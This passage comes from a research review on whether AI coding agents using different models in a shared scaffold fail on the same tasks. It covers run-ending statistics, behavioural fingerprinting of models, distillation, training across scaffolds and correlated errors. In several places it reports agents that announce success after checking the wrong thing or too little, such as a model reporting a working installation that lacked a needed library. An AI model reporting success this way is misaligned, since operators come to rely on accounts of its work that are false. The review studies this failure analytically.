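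The zeros under VERIFY may also follow from the labeling. Vats and Golev don't say whether Goose and OpenCode have a finishing tool. If a run in either one ends when the model replies without a tool call, a model that wrongly announced success would be counted under REASON. The zeros therefore only weakly support the paper's advice that users can trust OpenCode when it reports success, or its view that Goose reports failure honestly.

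Agents in OpenHands-SDK seem to have been less likely than those in the other two scaffolds to stop on their own when they failed these tasks. REASON and VERIFY both cover runs that the agent ended itself, so adding them together avoids the problem with finish calls. Together they make up 33 percent of unsolved runs in OpenHands-SDK, against 58 percent in each of the other two scaffolds, and the OpenHands-SDK share is lower with both models.

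How runs failed also depended on the model. In Goose, Qwen ran out of turns once and MiniMax eight times, and MiniMax had more timeouts than Qwen in all three scaffolds. With only two models and 25 to 33 unsolved runs in each configuration, the study can't establish that a pattern comes from the scaffold regardless of the model.

### Five models in one scaffold

Across a broader range of models, runs in the same scaffold can end in very different ways. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in OpenHands with the same prompts, tools and budgets. In each of the 51 tasks, the agent had to install the software behind a published research paper on a new machine.

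| Model | Solved | Failed: agent stopped | Failed: out of time | Failed: out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 | 4 | 1 |

The agent ended the run itself in 19 percent of DeepSeek's failures and 89 percent of GPT-5.4-Mini's. This difference is much larger than the one between scaffolds in Vats and Golev's study. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference between models, since GPT-5.3-Codex solved only two more tasks than DeepSeek but ended the run itself in 48 percent of its failures.

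The models did share one mistake. In all 32 failures where one of the three strongest models stopped by itself, it had run a meaningful check, but of the wrong thing or of too little. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex tested one installation on a toy model and reported success, although a library that the real experiment needed was missing. The scaffold's prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it told every agent to run a "simple smoke test" and not the full experiments, while the hidden grader ran a short version of the paper's real experiment. Running the same models with a different prompt would show whether the instruction was responsible.

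### A cause common to every scaffold

*Failure as a Process* examines what went wrong in a run rather than how it ended. It covers 21 configurations, pairing each of seven models with three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus-2). For each of 1,184 failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an explanation of the decisive error, and two people checked the draft against the full record.

In 57.9 percent of these runs, the agent misused available information, most often by acting on an assumption it had not checked. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so GPT-5 treated it as successful and built an entire website in the wrong place, with the first visible sign of trouble at step 23.

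The share ranged from 44 to 80 percent across configurations, but the scaffold averages were close: 54 percent in OpenHands, 58 percent in MiniSWE and 62 percent in Terminus-2. Because the cause is common in all three, no single scaffold can account for it. It might come from the models, the tasks, or something the scaffolds share. The category is also broad, so similar percentages could hide different mistakes.

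This finding is compatible with real differences in how runs end. With a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5's mistake would have been counted as running out of turns, and it would have been counted as a false success if GPT-5 had stopped before noticing the problem. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In many cases, the stopping rule probably determined only how a run ended after it had already gone wrong.

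The study can't show how often limits cause failures because it left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished. It acknowledges that excluding timeouts may have biased the results.

### Failing in the same way and on the same task

If two models both tend to time out, but on different tasks, each can still solve some tasks that the other doesn't. Vats and Golev's table contains only totals, so it doesn't show how often Qwen and MiniMax failed the same task in the same scaffold.

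Models can also fail the same task in different ways. All five models in DeployBench failed 19 of the 51 tasks. DeepSeek stopped by itself in only five of its failures, and GPT-5.4-Mini hit a limit in only five of its own. So on at least nine of the 19 tasks, GPT-5.4-Mini stopped by itself while DeepSeek ran out of time or steps. Using both models would still not have solved any of those tasks.

Different models sometimes fail the same task in the same way. On one legal task, Li and colleagues found that seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left, having earned 80 to 87 percent of the credit. They attribute such early finishes to poor self-checking by the models. They didn't run the same models in a second scaffold, so it is unknown whether the Terminus-2 scaffold contributed.

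## Differences between models that remain in a shared scaffold

Models from different providers keep many of their own working habits when they run in the same scaffold, and researchers can often tell from an agent's actions which model it uses. A shared scaffold therefore doesn't make all models act the same. However, these differences are much weaker evidence that the models are independent, because many of these habits have little effect on whether the agent succeeds.

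### Pairs with nearly the same score

Badertdinov and Golubev looked for differences between models that benchmark scores don't show. Their data cover 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations. They selected the 60 pairs of configurations that share a scaffold, use different models and have solve rates at most 1 percentage point apart on at least 50 common tasks. The median gap is 0.4 points.

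They compared each pair on six measures:

- the total number of actions;
- the share of actions spent exploring and reading code;
- the number of edits to files other than tests;
- the number of test runs;
- how often the agent immediately repeated a command that had just failed;
- the number of actions after the last useful one.

A pair differs on a measure if the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero. The table compares the 60 pairs with the rerun baseline.

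| Number of measures that differ | Same configuration, split in two | Different models, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Chance variation between runs can't explain these results. But even a small difference counts here if it is detectable. The two models in a pair may also have solved different tasks, since only their total scores match.

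Badertdinov and Golubev describe three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five attempts in the same scaffold, to show that differences remain when both models succeed. They chose these tasks as illustrations, so the differences may be larger than usual.

| Project | Actions: Opus 5 | Actions: GPT-5.6 Sol | Test runs: Opus 5 | Test runs: GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
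| pypsa | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| lsdb | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Some of the gap in run length may come from reasoning effort settings. In the wider comparison of 110 tasks, the Claude models ran at high effort and most of the GPT models at medium. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to extra high increased its actions per task from 24.2 to 43.4, about the same as Opus 4.7's 42.8. The share of its edits made with Python scripts changed little, from 69.0 percent to 72.7 percent. Run length therefore depends heavily on a setting the operator controls, while the preference for Python scripts seems to belong to the model.

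### Recognizing a configuration in unfamiliar code

Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether habits are consistent enough to identify a configuration. They split 413 code projects into two halves and used eight numbers to describe each of 111 configurations in each half. Four measure how much the agent explored, read, edited and tested. The others measure how evenly it spread its actions, how often it switched between types of action, whether it reviewed its changes after the last edit, and whether it stopped without a passing test. None of the eight uses scores, tool names or run length.

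The researchers matched each profile from one half with the most similar profile from the other half, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The best match came from the same configuration 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for random guessing. Differences between scaffolds can't explain this, because 107 of the 111 configurations ran in the same scaffold, and accuracy among those was 85.5 percent.

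The mix of tasks might explain part of the similarity between the two halves. If one configuration ran on tasks that need a lot of testing, its profile would show a lot of testing in both halves, whatever the model's habits. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that they did not fully control for this.

Their smaller test across programming languages avoids most of the problem. Sixteen configurations attempted the same 111 tasks, five times each, in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. For each task, the researchers subtracted the average over all configurations, so each profile showed only how a configuration differed from that average. They then matched profiles from three languages with profiles from the other two. The best match was correct 90.3 percent of the time, and 88.5 percent of the time among the 13 configurations that shared a scaffold. For those 13, accuracy fell to 46.2 percent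 on the worst split of the languages, still well above the 7.7 percent expected by chance.

### How LIDAR identifies a model

A service can advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDAR, which detects this by identifying the model inside a coding agent from its behavior. LIDAR uses three pairs of small coding tasks designed to bring out differences between models. Each pair has an ordinary version of a task and a version with one change.

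| Pair | Task | Change | Behavior of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The instructions require a test run | Whether the model checks its work without being told to |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, then fix a function that recognizes even numbers | The first test run fails with a temporary error | Whether the model retries, investigates or changes something |
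| RESOLVE | Make usernames lowercase and remove surrounding spaces | An existing test contradicts the instructions | Whether the model follows the instructions or the test |

The method then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts all six versions in fresh sessions. The six trajectories together form one sample.
2. LIDAR translates the scaffold's log into common types of action and calculates 272 features. Of these, 144 describe behavior on a particular version, such as retrying a failed test without looking into the cause. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six trajectories.
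3. It collects 15 reference samples for each known model.
4. It scores a new sample x against each known model c and picks the model with the highest score.

The score is

s_c(x) = log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t)]

where n is the number of reference samples for model c, dᵢ is the distance from x to reference sample i, and t sets how quickly a reference sample loses influence with distance. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model, and it allows for features that tend to rise and fall together. Before measuring distances, LIDAR moves each reference sample three quarters of the way toward the model's average, which limits the effect of unusual runs.

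Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families. It identified the correct model for 91.39 percent of samples in OpenCode, 96.30 percent in mini-swe-agent and 98.89 percent in OpenHands. Random guessing would be correct for about 4 percent. The models included close relatives, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the task was harder than telling providers apart.

Accuracy was lower when the true model might not be among the references. LIDAR correctly identified the model for 71 to 76 percent of samples from the 16 known models, depending on the scaffold. It wrongly matched 12 to 15 percent of samples from unknown models to a known one. Balanced accuracy was about 80 percent in each scaffold, averaging the share of samples from known models that were identified correctly and the share from unknown models that were rejected.

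The tasks were designed to separate models, so these figures probably overstate how easy identification would be in everyday work. The deliberate changes explain only part of LIDAR's success. Averaged over OpenCode and OpenHands, its accuracy was 95.1 percent with all six versions and still 87.9 percent with only the three ordinary ones. LIDAR does not rely on actions alone, since some of its features concern what a model writes about its work, such as a plan to run tests.

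Wang and colleagues fitted separate references for each scaffold, which is the main limitation of their study for the question of convergence. Their results show that models remain distinguishable within each of three scaffolds, but not whether a model keeps the same habits in another scaffold or whether two models are more alike when they share one.

### Two older models that were hard to tell apart

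Oderinwale trained a classifier that attributed trajectories to the right agent 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. Keeping the training and test tasks separate barely changed its accuracy, so the classifier was not simply recognizing tasks.

This figure mixes differences between models with differences between scaffolds. Six of the nine agents ran in SWE-agent, and the other three each used their own scaffold. The classifier identified the Agentless and Moatless agents almost perfectly. If it always got those two right, its accuracy on the other seven was about 82 percent.

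The exception was GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two models from different providers that both ran in SWE-agent. The classifier's F1 scores for them were between 0.20 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of an agent's trajectories the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that agent. Both models also had the same most distinctive pair of successive actions, which was creating a file and then editing it. For the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the pair was running a test and then editing.

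Oderinwale concludes that models released around the same time behave most alike. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent are the best example here of two providers' models acting almost interchangeably in one scaffold. It is unclear whether SWE-agent caused the similarity, since neither model ran in a second scaffold. Both models were also weak at these tasks, with GPT-4 solving 18.0 percent and Claude 3 Opus 11.7 percent, and may have struggled in similar ways.

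### Learning habits from another model

Training can make models more alike regardless of the scaffold. The most direct way is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. In Oderinwale's data, the student of Claude 3.7 was about half as far from its teacher as other pairs of models were from each other, although it was built on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from a different provider. The student and teacher also shared the same most distinctive pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test. But Oderinwale did not measure Qwen's behavior before the training, so some of the resemblance may predate it.

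Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this before-and-after comparison on simulated customer-service tasks in *When Agents Look the Same*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their similarity measure has three parts: which optional tools an agent uses, how it orders its checks and retries, and how it reuses the output of earlier calls. The first part leaves out tools that every successful agent used on a task, since shared use of those tools is not evidence of a model's preferences.

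After training, the student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no role in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. If the student had merely become more competent, its similarity to both models would probably have risen. The experiment covers only one student and one teacher, but 200 examples were enough to produce a clear shift.

Yang and colleagues also compared 18 models from eight providers in one simple scaffold on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Among models from other providers, similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 71.5 to 82.7 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2 with reasoning switched on was the most similar of these, almost level with Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 at 83.0 percent. GPT-5 scored 76.1 percent.

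One customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude and Kimi began by looking up the customer's account by email, which the task did not require. GPT-5 searched by name and postal code instead. All three completed the exchange.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi inherited Claude's habits. That is plausible, but similarity alone can't establish it, because two companies might also train their models for the same style of service. With reasoning switched off, Kimi's similarity fell to 77.9 percent, below GPT-4.1's 79.5 percent. Whatever the cause, an operator who uses Kimi alongside Claude for variety may get less of it than they would expect from two different providers.

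### Habits that converged and habits that did not

Successive Claude and GPT models also became more alike in some ways and less alike in others. Badertdinov and Golubev ran several generations in the same scaffold on the same 110 tasks. The figures in this table are for GPT models run at medium effort and Claude models run at high effort.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
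|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs with the quiet option | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| File reads with `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Edits with Python scripts | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| Actions per task | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |

The quiet option shortens the output of a test run. Opus 4.6 used it for less than a quarter of its test runs, and GPT-5.4 used it for nearly all of them. The difference had disappeared by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap in partial file reads with `sed -n` narrowed, but the gap in Python edits grew from 55 to 64 percentage points.

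The scaffold stayed the same, so it can't have caused these changes by itself. Quiet tests and partial file reads both save space in the model's context, so providers may have arrived at them separately by training for efficiency. A researcher who compared only the newest models would see near-perfect agreement on quiet tests and could easily attribute it to the scaffold.

### Training in one scaffold or many

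Much of this training now takes place inside scaffolds. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training in a single scaffold may make a model's strategies depend on that scaffold.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a scaffold into five parts (prompt, tools, feedback, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gives 243 combinations. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model in a single combination and another copy in 18, then tested both in Claude Code and in 18 combinations not used to train either. The table shows average scores over three benchmarks, calculated from the published results for one training method.

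| Training of Qwen3-4B | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| In one scaffold | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| In 18 scaffolds | 40.9 | 37.2 |

Training in one scaffold helped much more in scaffolds built from the same parts than in Claude Code. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, training in one scaffold lowered the Claude Code score from 6.8 to 5.8, while training in 18 scaffolds raised it to 14.8. *Harness-S* (2026) also found that training with several related scaffolds carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, though its trained model did worse in those two than in its main training scaffold.

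A model trained in one scaffold can perform nearly as well in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model DeepSWE solved 34.4 percent of tasks in the scaffold used for its training and 31.4 percent in one it was not trained in. The same change of scaffold made a much larger difference for Mistral's Devstral-2, which solved 34.9 percent in the first and 63.5 percent in the second.

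Some developers now train models in scaffolds that other companies built. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and Pi, and in DeepSeek's own scaffold. The developers also merged models from separate training runs to combine what each had learned. The final model solved between 65.5 and 74.2 percent of one set of coding tasks across eight scaffold configurations. It scored 65.6 percent in Codex, which the report does not list among the training scaffolds, and almost the same in OpenCode, one of the listed training scaffolds.

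Trajectories recorded in shared scaffolds also enter the training data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The developers deliberately kept each scaffold's reminders, planning steps and compaction in the data. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on successful trajectories from MiniMax-M2.5, collected in a simple loop, ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The resulting agent combines one company's base model with another company's recorded behavior, some of it collected in OpenAI's Codex, so the provider's name is a poor guide to where the agent's behavior came from.

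*MiMo-V2.6* instead trains on many small scaffolds written for the purpose. The stated reason is that commercial scaffolds bundle their features too tightly for developers to vary one at a time.

This trend could increase or decrease convergence. Models that train in the same popular scaffolds may learn the same habits, such as preferring Claude Code's editing tool. But a model that has trained in many scaffolds may carry its own habits from one to the next, so a shared scaffold may influence it less. The results above are mostly scores for one model at a time, so they don't show which effect is stronger. It would help to compare the actions of two providers' models before and after both train in the same scaffold.

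### Why an identifiable model may not be an independent one

A small difference in behavior can identify a model if it is observed over enough runs. Suppose that model A reviews its changes before finishing in 60 percent of runs and model B in 40 percent. A guess based on one run would be right 60 percent of the time. A guess based on what the model did in most of 25 runs would be right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 runs this rises to about 98 percent.

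Identification relies on many small differences. In the retrieval test, a configuration's two profiles typically had a similarity of 0.97 to each other and 0.91 to the closest other configuration. In LIDAR, the most informative group of related features supplied a median of 12 percent of the feature evidence in OpenCode and 10 percent in OpenHands, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80 percent.

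A difference in habits makes two models' failures more independent only if it changes which tasks they fail. On the hotel bug, one model might edit `count_nights` with a Python script and another with the built-in tool. A classifier could easily tell the two models apart, but if neither checks the invoice page, both will leave it broken.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found real failures of this kind when they compared 19 coding agents, which used 14 models in eight scaffolds. None of the agents solved 12 of the tasks, even though the correct fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in ten. In one of these tasks, the plotting library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user with a high-resolution screen saved and reloaded it. The fix took three lines, but it required knowing that the library stored the original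 resolution separately. Differences in how agents search and edit would not supply that knowledge.

Other habits probably affect failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeed more often when they gather context before editing and test more afterward, and that an agent keeps these strategies on both easy and hard tasks. On a one-line fix in the web framework Django, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions in SWE-agent and GPT-4 took 36. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Having Claude as a second model clearly helped here, but mainly because Claude was better. The example doesn't show that two equally capable models would each solve tasks the other fails.

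Models with similar habits don't necessarily fail on the same tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, Yang and colleagues found that Kimi and Claude agreed on optional tools 66 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both failed, Kimi agreed with Claude 36 percent of the time and with GPT-5 39 percent, although it remained closer to Claude in how it ordered its calls and reused their results. Yang and colleagues warn that models with a common teacher may no longer check each other independently. That depends on which tasks each model fails, which their similarity scores don't measure.

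## Whether different models in one scaffold fail on the same tasks

Different models in one scaffold fail on the same tasks far more often than they would if their failures were independent. But models also make many of the same mistakes without a scaffold, so a shared failure doesn't show that the scaffold caused it. The best available experiments don't establish how much the scaffold contributes.

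### Errors that models share without a scaffold

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
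|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline because two unrelated models will often pick the same wrong answer when it is especially tempting. The statistic also doesn't measure how often both models fail, so two models could fail together on only a few questions and still give the same wrong answer every time they do.

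Agreement was higher between models from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because two accurate models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a growing share of their recorded errors.

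*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. Across ten benchmarks, the pairs still shared more wrong answers than the baseline predicted, so tempting wrong answers can't explain all of the overlap. Question difficulty might explain some of the rest, since the baseline assumes that whether one model misses a question is unrelated to whether the other does.

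The same study measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their responses together. Shared errors averaged 0.17 for the 20% of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the 20% with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum.

Other tests without agent scaffolds also found large overlaps:

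- *Legal questions.* In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 percent.
- *Forecasts.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.
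- *Judging.* *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about two independent judges.

### A second run or a second model

An operator needs to know how much less errors overlap between two different models than between two runs of the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of overlap in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They tested four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one true and one false answer.

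The errors of two different models had an average correlation of 0.40, which is far from independent but lower than the 0.68 for two runs of the same model. Ten agents on the same model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents with the cross-model correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2. The agents answered alone, so trading in a market can't have caused these correlations.

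Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the Tulu 3 series of open models, this step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. But these correlations are between repeated runs of the same model, so they show that the training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, not whether it makes different companies' models more alike.

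Error correlation also depended on prompts, falling from 0.60 to 0.44 when ten agents running Llama received different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert. Mixing Llama with Qwen brought it to 0.40, only slightly lower. Identical prompts may therefore explain some of the overlap in errors between agents that share a scaffold.

### Programs written without a scaffold

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems by writing complete programs in five languages. They used three styles of prompt and no agent scaffold to run the code and return errors. They discarded the 40.8 percent of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

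In 66 percent of pairs of programs written for the same problem, both programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, this was true of 72 percent of pairs.

They then simulated majority votes. A single program passed every test 88 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91 percent of the time. The table compares this improvement with what independent failures would have produced.

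| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one prompt style | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two prompt styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most. Changing the prompt style made little difference, whereas assigning roles had a larger effect in the experiment by Begin and colleagues. Telling a model to act as a skeptic could plausibly help it reject a popular misconception, but asking for an unconventional program does not teach it an algorithm it doesn't know.

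No pairing of models beat the best model alone. Votes among programs from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were fully correct 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for GPT-OSS by itself.

The overlap in failed tests may understate how often programs share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. On one problem about connected regions of a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged.

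They also found that stronger models' failures overlap less with those of other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measure different kinds of overlap. Weak models that guess on a multiple-choice question will often choose different wrong answers. When they write programs, they may share simple faults that stronger models avoid. For example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly on one problem, and the strongest models wrote none of them. An operator therefore can't assume that stronger models' failures will overlap more, or less, on every kind of work.

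### Two agents in the same pipeline

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether different models in one scaffold fail on the same tasks. Two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Agent A always ran Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Agent B ran the same model, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each version of the pipeline attempted 6,000 tasks.

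An agent failed if it broke any of a task's hard rules. Ordinary code checked the rules, so the biases of a language-model judge can't have caused the overlap. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Agent B | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | B fails when A has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% |
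| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B (another vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% |

Replacing the second Mistral Small with Gemma lowered the joint failure rate by only about three percentage points. Even with a model from another vendor, the agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

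The experiment had three planned arrangements of agents. In the first, agent A handed its work to agent B, so A's mistakes could spoil B's input and make them fail together even if they had no weakness in common. The other two avoided this problem because they had no handoff. In the second, three agents received each task separately and code took a two-of-three vote. In the third, two agents worked in parallel and code merged their results. The table shows log odds ratios, where 0 means independence. Some values in the last two rows were calculated from the published differences between conditions.

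| Arrangement | Same model | Same vendor | Another vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff from A to B | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Three agents, two-of-three vote | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Two agents in parallel | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The agents still failed together without a handoff, so bad input from the first agent can't be the only cause. But the association was weaker, which suggests that the handoff contributed to it.

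A second model also looks more useful in the voting arrangement than in the handoff, and voting is closer to how an operator would use a backup. In voting, when both agents ran the same model, both failed on 83 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. With another vendor's model as the second agent, the figure was about 64 percent. In the handoff, it was 90 percent with the same model and 79 percent with another vendor's.

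### What the vendor result can show

Bhardwaj and colleagues registered a prediction that failures would overlap most when the model was the same, less when the models differed but came from the same vendor, and least when they came from different vendors. In all three arrangements, overlap was higher for the same model than for different models from the same vendor. Overlap was not consistently higher for models from the same vendor than for models from different vendors, which they report as a null result.

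These results are weak evidence that vendors make no difference. The log odds ratio was lower for the cross-vendor pair in every arrangement, and with two agents in parallel the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues call that result conflicting because the Jaccard overlap showed no clear difference. More importantly, each vendor condition had only one model, so the comparison shows only whether Gemma 3 12B overlaps less with Mistral Small than Ministral 8B does. Another pair of models could give a different answer, and the researchers warn against basing a purchasing policy on the comparison.

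The researchers ran the conditions one after another over about four hours, so a change in the inference service could have looked like an effect of the model. A general change in the service would probably also have changed the log odds ratio for the control pair, two agents in the voting arrangement that always ran Mistral Small. That ratio stayed between 5.1 and 5.3, close to the 5.0 of the pair under test when its two agents also shared a model.

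The control can't separate a model's particular weaknesses from its overall ability. Ministral failed far more tasks than Mistral Small, so swapping them changed both. A better test would use two models that fail equally often but come from different lines of training.

A much stronger model can prevent joint failures by rarely failing. In a secondary test, Grok 4.5 took agent A's place and failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks. Mistral Small, now in second position, failed 113 tasks, including all 33 that Grok failed. The two still failed together on only 1.7 percent of tasks because Grok failed so few.

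These agents were also much simpler than coding agents. Each reply could contain at most 160 tokens, and the tasks came from only six templates. If some templates were hard for every model, that alone could produce a large overlap in failures. Comparing failures within each template would show how much of the overlap comes from template difficulty.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with agents

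In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor by checking 15 geometric conditions on radar points. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

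Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents. They used 23 models in five scaffolds and asked each combination to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the original experiment's screening of 200 test cases. On a million new inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115.36 if they had failed independently.

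Nearly all of these shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs rejected some points that do fit.

According to the published counts, there were 121 pairs of programs in which both failed on exactly the same inputs. It follows from this count and the vote results that 18 of the 48 programs shared the mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. Pooling the languages therefore raised the number of joint failures only from 419 within each language to 429 overall.

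Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs within a scaffold and across scaffolds. The correlation is defined only when each program in a pair fails at least once.

| Pair | Pairs compared | Failed on exactly the same inputs | Zero or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different scaffolds | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |

Programs from the same scaffold had somewhat more similar failures, but the scaffold may not be the reason. Every scaffold except OpenCode ran only its own vendor's models, and some programs came from the same model and differed only in language. The useful comparison would be between OpenCode's Qwen and Gemma programs, which came from different vendors' models in the same scaffold.

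No single scaffold can be responsible for the main bug, because 87 pairs of programs from different scaffolds failed on exactly the same inputs. The 11 Codex programs that passed the screening had no failures, so in this experiment an operator would have done better to choose Codex than to mix scaffolds at random.

### How voting helped despite the shared bug

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote on each input. The average number of failures fell by about two thirds, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. They take this as strong evidence that combining programs from different agents is useful.

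The benefit came mostly from removing failures that other programs did not share. This breakdown follows from the published counts.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs that 18 programs fail | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

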